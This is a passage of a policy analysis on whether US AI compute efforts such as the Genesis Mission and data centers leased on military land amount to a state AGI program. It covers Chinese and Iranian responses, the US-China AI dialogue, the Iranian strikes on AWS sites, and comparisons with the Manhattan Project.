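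All these texts were written before Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, when American officials still described Genesis as AI for science. Anyone at Fudan who returns to the Energy Department's website will see the new wording. In English, the capital letters and the space hint that "Super Intelligence" is a label. Chinese has no capitals or spaces between words, so that hint is lost in the natural translation, 超级智能, which is the ordinary word for a machine far more intelligent than any human.

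## What have China's government and armed forces said and done?

Chinese officials have said far more about American attempts to hold back China's AI industry than about what the United States is building at home. In public they reject the idea of an AI race and complain about chip controls and accusations of theft. China has launched its own AI system for science, kept building data centers and opened talks with Washington on AI risks. Some American officials and investors accuse Beijing of stirring up opposition to data centers in the United States, though they have produced little evidence.

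### What the ministries object to

At a Foreign Ministry press conference on June 5, 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV asked about Western reports that the AI race had become a contest between China and the United States. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI should not belong to major countries or be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*. She listed China's alternatives, including a Global AI Governance Initiative and a proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A question from a state broadcaster lets a spokesperson state a position the government wants heard, and her answer seems aimed at countries that worry about being left out. Mao did not mention American data centers or AGI.

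Officials speak more sharply when Washington accuses or restricts Chinese companies. On April 24, Bloomberg asked another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about a White House claim that China was stealing American AI intellectual property on an industrial scale. He called the claim groundless. *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), an English report from the state news agency Xinhua, says he also told the United States to stop "technological coercion". The ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026*, has "containment" in the same place. Guo was answering a question about theft, though out of context either word could sound like a response to the American build-out.

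The Commerce Ministry took a similar position in the summer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, and American critics accused the company of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the statement as Beijing's first direct response to the accusation.

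In November, China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed new American rules that limit remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, the Communist Party's English-language tabloid. The rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't buy.

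All of these complaints are about the United States slowing China down. They are poor evidence of how Beijing judges American intentions, because they fit both a government that sees an ordinary, if bitter, technological competition and one that secretly fears an American AGI project. A government with that fear would want the chips even more.

An English-language search found no official Chinese comment on the Genesis Mission, only essays by think-tank researchers such as Li Yan. Officials may well have discussed it in Chinese.

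### The armed forces on the Pentagon's AI suppliers

China's Defense Ministry has commented on the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked spokesperson Jiang Bin about reports that the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that same month.

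Jiang answered that people must keep control of all relevant weapon systems to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He seems to have meant weapons that escape their operators' control. Most talk of an AGI race stems from a different fear, that a rival's AI will work as intended and give the rival overwhelming power.

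Jiang was discussing how the Pentagon uses commercial models, and his answer doesn't cover commercial data centers on land leased from the Army and Air Force. It also doesn't show whether *PLA Daily* or other outlets of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have written about those leases.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the PLA has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. If so, the PLA has a reason to define human control loosely, whatever its spokesperson says about the Pentagon.

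### A science system and a building program

On December 23, 2025, a month after Trump signed the Genesis order, China launched an AI agent on its National Supercomputing Network (SCNet), which links more than 30 computing centers. A researcher types a request in ordinary language, and the agent divides the task into steps, allocates computing power, runs simulations, analyzes the data and writes a report. It supports nearly 100 scientific workflows in fields such as materials science and biotechnology. The network's operators, who have an obvious interest in promoting it, say that work that used to take a scientist a full day now takes about an hour.

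A *South China Morning Post* article, reprinted in Malaysia's *The Star* as *China launches super-powered AI science system*, presented the launch as a challenge to Genesis. The main evidence for this is the timing, but China started SCNet in 2023 and opened its platform in April 2024. In August 2025, three months before Genesis, Beijing launched a national "AI+" initiative that called for using AI to speed up scientific discovery. The two Chinese experts quoted from the launch event talk about how research is changing and don't mention the American program. The article also describes Genesis as Washington's answer to "AI+", so it presents each country as responding to the other.

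A month is also very little time to build such a system from scratch. The two governments were more likely pursuing the same idea at about the same time, and if Genesis had any effect on China's launch, it was probably on the timing or promotion.

The Star also says that China had already deployed its system at scale for more than a thousand "potential institutional users". That figure counts institutions that could use the agent, so the number that do may be lower. Even so, China had a comparable product in some kind of service seven months before the Energy Department showed its recorded demonstration of the Genesis platform. Chinese officials who believed Chinese press reports would have had little reason to think that Genesis was about to put the United States ahead.

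China is also building data centers. Press reports describe a plan for a state-run network that would cost about $295 billion over five years. That is $59 billion a year, less than half of what the backers of Stargate, a private American venture, promised to spend annually. If the reports are right, the Chinese state would run the machines itself, while private tenants control those on US federal land. The Chinese plan would therefore be closer to a state AI program in ownership and control than the American leases are, but calling it a state AGI program would require evidence that the machines were meant for developing AGI.

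Chinese AI companies face little of the local opposition that American ones do, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026). Chips are a bigger problem for them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under license, because China was trying to develop its own. He guessed that China was "probably many years behind", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending American export controls at the time, so his estimate warrants some caution. Chinese scholars publicly recommend the same strategy of self-reliance that he described.

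### One dialogue with two names

The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, as Guo confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, chaired the first session of this new dialogue in the United States in September, during a round of trade negotiations. The Commerce Ministry announced the session on September 24, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

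Xi was then on a state visit to the United States, and at its end both governments announced a continuing dialogue. They describe most of the substance the same way but use different names for the dialogue. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the governments also gave different accounts of what was agreed about military AI.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
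| Name | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A channel to help de-escalate serious incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military actions | Xi called for AI to remain always under human control |

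The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also gives the American name for the talks. The term doesn't appear in China's announcement, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) carried on September 26. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, according to press reports, but has not adopted it. Two days later, Guo still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He added that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

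In November, Phoenix, a Hong Kong-based broadcaster, translated the American label as 超级智能 (superintelligence) when it reported that the United States would make the subject a focus of its talks with China in Shenzhen. The report, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), puts the term in quotation marks, marking it as someone else's phrase. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent on "SI" and explains the abbreviation only as "superintelligence", so a reader could easily think that the two powers were negotiating over machines far smarter than people.

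The agenda is more ordinary than that. In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also mentions a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. The governments announced the channel in September without giving a starting date or saying which incidents would justify its use or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

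Trade officials run the dialogue, which also suggests that Beijing does not believe Washington is close to building a decisive weapon. If it did, it would probably want generals or intelligence officers in the room. This is only a hint, because governments can keep military and intelligence contacts secret.

Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account relayed by Global Times, Xi spoke of AI in general and did not single out the armed forces. The two versions are compatible, and Jiang had endorsed human control of weapons in March, so Xi may well have agreed. But without a text, neither side has defined a "major" action or what counts as human involvement, and neither could show that the other had broken the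 agreement.

It is not known whether the formal exchange due in November took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had set it for November 27 and were negotiating the agenda and participants. Searches in English and Chinese found no account of the meeting, which could mean that the governments postponed it or that nobody publicized it. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen touched on AI safety, so it could generously be counted as the promised exchange.

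### Is Beijing behind opposition to American data centers?

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, several prominent Americans blamed China for local resistance to data centers. Trump said that China "could not be happier" with the resistance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed worries about water use as "propaganda by our adversaries". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department is among those that must offer federal land for data centers, said that foreign propaganda was flooding the places where companies wanted to build. Kevin O'Leary, an investor financing a large data center in Utah, claimed that malicious Chinese accounts were behind the protests and spoke of a resistance fund worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

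Burgum and O'Leary offered no concrete evidence, according to the Russian-language news site The Insider, which summarized an investigation by *The Washington Post*. O'Leary's team could point only to tens of thousands of dollars of possibly foreign money in public filings. Think tanks close to Trump and the technology industry published reports alleging a coordinated foreign campaign, but they documented only grants from foreign donors to American environmental groups. The groups called the accusations false.

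OpenAI has better evidence of a much smaller effort. In June it banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users were producing social media posts that blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, in what OpenAI called an "apparent covert influence operation". The social network X later published findings that included similar images. Tim Higgins described both in a *Wall Street Journal* column that Hindustan Times republished. Albert Zhang, who works on detecting misuse at OpenAI, said the case was worth disclosing for what it suggested about Chinese intentions. He also said some of the posts had about three views, and that OpenAI was not claiming foreigners were behind the whole debate.

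Even this evidence has gaps. The people running an account in China may not work for the Chinese government, and Andy Masley, a researcher who often argues against exaggerated claims about data centers' water use, thought the posts looked more like the work of a general-purpose bot farm seeking attention. OpenAI and Musk also need new data centers, so both benefit if the public comes to see opposition as foreign. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says Chinese propaganda against data centers is a real problem but has warned that telling opponents that Beijing bought their opinions is bad politics.

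Opposition is too widespread for posts like these to explain it. In one poll, 62% of Michigan voters opposed data center development in the state, and Gallup found that a large majority of Americans opposed construction in their own areas. Residents fighting a Google project in Oklahoma and Musk's xAI in Tennessee say they pay for their lawsuits with small donations collected at barbecues and door to door. The complaint about electricity also has a real basis, since The Insider reports that the data center boom has already raised American power prices noticeably.

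Someone in China probably ran a small campaign against American data centers, but none of the accusers has shown that the government ordered it or that it changed many minds. Even proof of an official campaign would be weak evidence that the government was acting on concerns about AGI, because a government that only wanted its own companies to catch up would also have reason to slow American construction.

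## How do other countries read American AI compute?

Iran is the only rival, China included, to have bombed American-owned data centers. The reasons it gave concerned the war it was fighting at the time, and none of its statements quoted in the English, French and Russian reports mentions AGI. Russian and European writers mostly see the Genesis Mission as a bid for technological leadership that depends on private companies. There is much less evidence of what the Russian, Japanese and European governments think.

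### What Iran hit

The United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran on February 28, 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to the French technology article *L'Iran menace « d'anéantir complètement et totalement » le centre de données*. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, and Amazon said a drone had landed near it (Fortune, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments and delivery apps went down across the region, and that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict.

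AWS divides each region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centers, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The March strikes badly damaged two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the usual backups didn't work. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

The strikes destroyed a good deal of equipment and some data. In September AWS announced that it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. But it had been urging Bahrain customers to move their work elsewhere since March, and most had done so before the region failed. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) reports that most customers of the lost UAE zone had also resumed operations in other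 regions.

The UAE is rethinking a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States, according to six people who spoke to Reuters for *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its options include spreading the buildings out, putting some underground and making them blast-resistant. The Emirati government apparently still wants American compute, but now has to plan for attacks on it.

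### The reasons Iran gave

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that claimed the attacks, has given several reasons for its strikes and threats.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Stated reason | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | AWS in Bahrain | To identify its role in enemy military and intelligence work | Amazon confirmed damage |
| April | AWS in Bahrain | Assassinations of Iranians | AWS confirmed that a second zone failed that month |
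| April 3 | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | American threats to Iranian power plants | A threat only |
| July 21 | AWS in Bahrain | American strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear plant site | No independent confirmation in early reports |

The first reason comes from Fars, a news agency close to the IRGC, which wrote that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Taken literally, this odd wording means that Iran attacked the site to find out what it was used for. 72news.ru's *КСИР ударил по крупнейшему дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне* has the same wording in Russian, so the oddness probably doesn't come from a bad English translation.

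The suspicion behind this was reasonable. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude model for certain intelligence tasks, and several news organizations reported that the military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. But Kahn notes that it is not known whether the attacks disrupted any military computing.

It is also unclear who chose the targets. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says it is largely irrelevant to the strategic picture whether Iran's leaders or a more junior commander made the decision. That may be right for companies deciding where to build, but who decided matters more for anyone trying to learn Iran's motives. If a local commander picked the site, the IRGC may have come up with the official reason afterwards.

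Later statements widened the list of targets. Tasnim, another news agency with IRGC ties, published about 30 locations across the Middle East that it called "enemy technology infrastructure" (Desmarais, 2026). On March 31 the IRGC threatened 18 companies and accused American technology and AI firms of a leading part in attacks on Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). The 18 included Boeing, Tesla and HP, so the list did not single out AGI developers. A strike hit Amazon's Bahrain facility a day after the threat, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The IRGC said it had "attacked and destroyed" the site and would punish the companies more severely if the assassinations continued (Ynet News, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*).

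The IRGC presented the attack it claimed in July purely as retaliation. Sputnik International's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) relayed its explanation, which was about Darkhovin and had nothing to do with computing. Fars reported several cruise missiles and a destroyed data center, but neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed this when *Iran Reports "Destruction" of AWS Data Center in Bahrain* appeared. The AWS region had been offline since April, so even a successful attack would have interrupted little service.

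### The threat to Stargate

The best place to look for a fear of AGI is the threat by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) against Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center on a larger campus in Abu Dhabi. The data center's partners include Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI, which says it wants to build AGI. The site was still under construction when the IRGC threatened it. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the first 200 megawatts, roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, were due in 2026, out of a planned gigawatt. Bombing the site for what it might later produce would have been preventive action, an attack on a capability before it becomes a threat.

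In the IRGC's video, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari promised "complete and utter annihilation" of Israeli power and communications facilities, and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders, if Washington carried out its threats against Iranian power plants. The camera then zoomed in on the Stargate site. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes the same condition.

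The Iranian commanders' offer to leave OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site alone in exchange for the safety of their power stations is strong evidence against an AGI motive. If they had feared what OpenAI would build there, they would have had little reason to make that offer. They seem to have picked the site because it was expensive, famous, American and within range.

The Ukrainian news site Focus, covering the threat in *Иран может "убить" искусственный интеллект*, describes the wider Stargate venture as infrastructure for AI and "in particular" for AGI. This description is the journalist's own background, and the passages quoted from Zolfaghari contain nothing like it. The IRGC may have said more in Persian than foreign reporters translated.

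### A military asset today or AGI tomorrow

A state can have two reasons for attacking a data center. It may believe that the machines are helping its enemy fight now, by storing intelligence or running a model that picks targets. Or it may believe that they will eventually produce an AGI that gives their owner overwhelming power. The first reason depends on who uses the site today and mostly disappears when the fighting stops, while the second applies even in peacetime and to sites the military has never used.

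Iran's statements all fit the first ground or simple retaliation. The strikes are therefore poor evidence that a state would use force to stop an AGI program. They show that a state already at war will hit commercial data centers if it thinks the enemy's military uses them. They also show that such sites are fragile. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told the *Financial Times* that destroying some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline.

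The first ground could also apply to some sites on federal land. The Army expects access to computing power at Fort Bliss and Dugway, which would give a wartime enemy a reason to target them regardless of what the tenants were training. Attacking a base in Texas would be a far graver step than hitting a commercial building in Bahrain.

American military writers have drawn broader conclusions than Iran's statements support. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that AI sites belong among the expected targets because American and allied forces increasingly rely on them to make decisions. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026), David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, said the attacks proved that data centers are an extension of national power. He also predicted that the country with the best data infrastructure would have a "decisive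 advantage" in war. He was thinking of sensors, logistics and targeting, and he wanted Americans to stop opposing new data centers, so his comments don't show how other countries view AGI.

### Russian writers see private companies in charge

Two Russian articles on the Genesis Mission emphasize how much of American AI is in private hands. One of them, *ИИ на службе ядерного арсенала: новый Манхэттенский проект?* ("AI in the Service of the Nuclear Arsenal: A New Manhattan Project?") from the military news site Topwar, describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory put ChatGPT on Venado, a supercomputer on a closed network, in 2025. Scientists there use AI to help model how warheads behave, because the United States has not exploded one since the early 1990s.

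Although its subject is about as military as American government AI gets, the article is fairly relaxed in tone. It treats AI as a tool for calculation and dismisses comparisons with Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. It likens the concentration of people and resources to that of the Manhattan Project, and data centers to the plants that once enriched uranium and made plutonium. The comparison with these plants is nearly literal at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, where data centers are planned on sites that housed them.

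Like Zhang Zhipeng, though, the writer thinks private companies now lead where the state did in the 1940s. The writer also thinks, like Li Yan, that no country can keep knowledge of AI to itself. Topwar puts the cost of Genesis at $320 million, a small fraction of what federal agencies had pledged by the project's first anniversary, so Topwar's readers would be unlikely to see it as a crash program.

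The second article, *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD are putting more than $1 billion into the Mission, compared with an expected $100 million in new federal money. It argues that this is deliberate, because Washington wants the owners of chips and data centers to carry most of the cost while it cuts public research budgets.

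The iXBT article also describes National Compute, a platform meant to pool 2 gigawatts of computing capacity from laboratories and cloud companies by 2030, with 750 megawatts already reserved. A related product would let government agencies test AI models against confidential criteria, so developers could not train for the answers. The AI companies would get the results and decide for themselves whether to deploy a model. If that is accurate, the government would have less say over these models than a regulator normally has over a new drug.

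Both articles are journalism for a general audience. They don't reveal what Russian officials or the General Staff think.

### European comment: science as power

Enrique Dans, a Spanish business school professor, takes Genesis more seriously than the Russian writers do. In *Genesis*, Dans (2026) argues that the comparison with the Manhattan Project falls short because the wartime program produced one terrible and decisive technology, while Genesis is supposed to be a machine for producing discoveries. He calls Genesis "power politics" rather than ordinary science policy, and says that whoever masters AI-driven research will control how new industries are invented.

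A rival could find that alarming without believing in AGI. But the Energy Department's own target, to double the productivity of research in ten years, is more modest. It works out at about 7% a year, which would leave a competitor time to respond. Dans also thinks China is well placed to respond, citing figures published by *Nature* that show Chinese AI publications rising from 60,100 in 2015 to 273,900 in 2024, when they made up 28.7% of the world total.

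The Bulgarian site Pogled.info comes closest to describing a state project. Its article *Проект „Генезис“* presents the Mission as a state mobilization of science, capital and industry by which Washington hopes to regain sole technological leadership. It says technology and finance giants will follow a single plan, with the government as intermediary. But it also says the Trump administration wants a market-driven AI industry with as little regulation as possible, which is hard to reconcile with central direction. The article's phrase "closed cycle" of research echoes the White House's "closed-loop" experiments, though readers could mistake it for a reference to secrecy.

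French commentary on Stargate UAE is similar. *L'Iran menace* calls the project commercial, geopolitical and symbolic, an expression of America's ambition to dominate AI with help from Gulf allies. None of these writers describes American compute as an arms program. They also say little about dependence on American suppliers, although the Gulf outages showed it when customers had to wait for Amazon to tell them whether they would ever get their data back. These sources are a professor's blog, an opinion site and a technology site, so they don't represent the views of European governments, which may be quite different.

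### What a foreign partner implies

Japan is a partner in the Genesis Mission, but the evidence doesn't include the terms of the partnership or the Japanese government's own account of its purpose. Any claim that the government sees the program mainly as science, as industrial policy or as part of its alliance with the United States would be a guess.

An announced partner still makes a secret national project less likely, because a second government's officials and scientists will know about at least part of the work. The United States has also been open about the program in international forums. The OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, has listed it in its public database of AI policies since June 2026, under the name *Genesis Mission*, in an entry that a national contact point supplied.

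A project with foreign partners can still threaten countries outside it. The original Manhattan Project had British and Canadian partners, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos. Washington did not share the work with the Soviet Union, and after the war Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain too. Japan is a US treaty ally, so a suspicious official in Beijing could see its participation as evidence of a bloc closed to China. Japanese researchers may get access only to the unclassified parts of the platform, in which case Tokyo could not vouch for what the weapons laboratories do with the rest.

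## Do the facts support the reading of a state AGI program?

The public evidence does not support the reading of a state AGI program. In such a program, the government would direct, fund and control an effort to build AGI, and neither the Genesis Mission nor the leased data centers fit that description. The Pentagon has proposed something closer, a network of government-owned AI data centers that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Congress had not funded the network by late November 2026, and the network's stated purpose is military computing.

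The Manhattan Project is a fair but imperfect comparison. American officials chose it themselves, but the US-China commission's 2024 proposal relied on contracts with private companies, so a state AGI program could look quite unlike the wartime project.

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | Leased data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Government owned the plants and laboratories; contractors ran many of them | Government owns the laboratories; companies own the leading general-purpose models | Government owns the land; tenants own the rest |
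| Single goal | An atomic bomb | 26 challenges, later 33 | No common goal |
| Secrecy | Most workers did not know what they were making | Public grants, some classified work | Public offers; tenants' work is private |
| Guaranteed money | About $2 billion, hidden in the War Department's budget | Pledges and yearly appropriations | Private investment |
| Control of staff and patents | Army restricted scientists; government took the patents | Mostly university and laboratory staff; ownership by agreement | Tenants' own staff and property |
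| Exclusive government use | Yes | Only for classified work | No, mainly commercial |

### Who owns the machines and who uses them

Private companies did much of the Manhattan Project's work, so their involvement in Genesis is weak evidence for or against a state AGI program. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government paid for the plant, owned it and took everything it made.

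The tenants supply the money on the leased land. Carlyle and CyrusOne are each likely to invest billions of dollars at Fort Bliss and Dugway under 50-year leases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). Investors who put in that much will want paying customers, whatever share of the computing the Army takes in return for its land.

In late November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more sites, including Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and several depots. In the solicitation, quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), the Army says it prefers "commercial data center projects" with their own power plants and won't consider a data center alone. According to iXBT, it will consider a power plant without a data center. The Army doesn't commit to investing or to buying electricity or computing, but it requires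 the developer to be able to restore power to the base within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for 14 days. If the Army wanted the land for AGI, it would probably consider a data center alone but not a power plant alone.

Genesis is closer to the wartime model, because the government owns the laboratories and decides who uses their computers. Solstice, the machine planned for Argonne, would have about as many Nvidia chips as the first phase of Stargate UAE. The Energy Department could probably train a large general-purpose model on it by putting other work aside for a few months.

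So far, though, private companies do most frontier training in commercial data centers. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Gil has been vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. The $1.2 billion request that both chambers of Congress rejected would have paid for several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

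### One goal or twenty-six

The Manhattan Project tried several ways of enriching uranium and also made plutonium, all to build a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* instead proposes using AI for many different purposes, including treating about 90 million gallons of radioactive tank waste, speeding up building permits, running particle accelerators and predicting how much water power plants will have.

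A suspicious reader could reasonably reply that a single AI able to do all that work would be close to AGI, so the list might describe one goal in 26 ways. Some of the department's wording fits that reading. In the minerals challenge, the department calls for "an AI that can reason scientifically", and in the biotechnology challenge it aims to improve AI's reasoning about long causal chains under uncertainty.

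Most of the work is much narrower than that. For the tank waste, the department wants a model trained on three decades of records from its treatment plants. Elsewhere it wants digital twins, detailed simulations of a particular machine or plant that engineers update with real measurements. The 12 larger projects that won funding in October include a digital twin of a fusion device and an assistant that helps tune a rare-isotope separator, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). A program aimed at AGI would more likely concentrate its best people and chips on a few very large training runs than spread small grants over hundreds of teams.

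### What the government hides

Only a few congressional leaders knew what the Manhattan Project's money was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, agreed to leave the project alone and learned the details only after he became president. The secrecy still failed against the Soviet Union, which had spies inside Los Alamos.

The list of the first 278 Genesis projects is public. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that it includes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on separating rare earths and a Los Alamos project on qualifying nuclear fuel. The Mission also has a classified part, and outsiders can't tell how large it is.

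The Pentagon may also be getting less open. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the Pentagon's renamed AI office to tell the public as much as it used to. This is a weak sign of a hidden program, since the office had just changed its name and redesigned its website.

The Army and Air Force publish their offers to lease land for data centers, but a commercial tenant has no general duty to disclose what it trains there. Ordinary business confidentiality could therefore conceal a good deal of government work.

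### Money that Congress can refuse

The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. That is roughly $35 billion at today's prices, or close to $300 billion as the same share of today's economy.

Genesis began by reusing what the Energy Department already had, without new money or emergency powers, according to *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for a science cloud, AI models and related projects. Awards to project teams in July and October 2026 added roughly $400 million.

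The $5 billion that federal agencies have pledged is far more, but some of it may be existing work under a new name, because the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts datasets and research facilities as contributions alongside grants. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. The $1.3 billion depends on a defense budget that Congress had not passed by late November.

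The Senate's draft would give the Energy Department $54.2 billion in total, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, and its cap on Genesis-related work is less than 1% of that. The White House also proposed cuts that would be odd for a government on a crash program. It asked Congress to cut the department's Office of Science by 13% and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic AI research, by 55%.

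### People and patents

At Los Alamos the Army read scientists' mail and restricted their travel, and inventors on the Manhattan Project signed their patent rights over to the government. Gil has no such powers. According to CSIS, the Energy Department struggles to hire AI specialists because industry pays much better, and budget cuts and departures have shrunk its workforce. Universities lead most of the first projects, so many of the researchers aren't federal employees.

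Trump's order leaves it to the department and its partners to agree on who owns their inventions. Tenants on leased federal land hire their own staff, and the government has not announced any claim to their inventions.

### The nuclear weapons work

Genesis is partly a weapons program. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven of the original 26 challenges as focused on nuclear weapons and national security. Three deal with other people's weapons and materials: detecting and responding to a nuclear or radiological attack, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting smuggling or secret production. The other four would help the United States maintain and modernize its own arsenal by using AI to search old test records, schedule and steer experiments, speed up production at hazardous plants, and pass designs more quickly to factories.

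The count of seven is conservative because it excludes a materials challenge with "Strategic Deterrence" in its title. The list of challenges had grown to 33 by July 2026, and one addition would use AI agents to design weapons components faster.

None of this requires AGI. Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in security and technology, told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers" and that nobody in government proposes to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Weapons laboratories have bought the fastest computers they could get for decades. They would probably want these tools whether or not Washington had an AGI program, so the challenges are good evidence of a military purpose but poor evidence of AGI.

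### The AI companies and the Army

Frontier AI companies work with the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos has installed ChatGPT, for example, and several of the companies, including Anthropic, were among the partners announced for Genesis. This is some evidence for a state AGI program, which would need these companies' people and methods. But Los Alamos is using a model that a company had already built, whereas a state program would have the company build one for the government.

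The government has also driven a leading developer away. In March 2026 Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon, was missing from the Energy Department's list of Genesis Mission collaborators. The department was reviewing all its contracts with the company on Trump's instructions, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. By contrast, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, overruled his own security officers in 1943 to keep Robert Oppenheimer because he thought the project couldn't do without him. The break with Anthropic may not have lasted, since a 2026 Russian report names the company among the Mission's private contributors.

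Army leaders treat the data centers as strategically important. *The Soldier's Servant*, a personal essay by Cowan, goes further and argues that AI and data centers are military technology, by the government's own account under two presidents. Both administrations did tie AI to national security. But the essay also treats the US-China commission's call for an AGI program as a request from the federal government, when the commission only advises Congress. Governments call many commercial things strategic, including ports and steel mills, so calling the data centers strategic is little evidence of an AGI program.

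### The Super Intelligence Force

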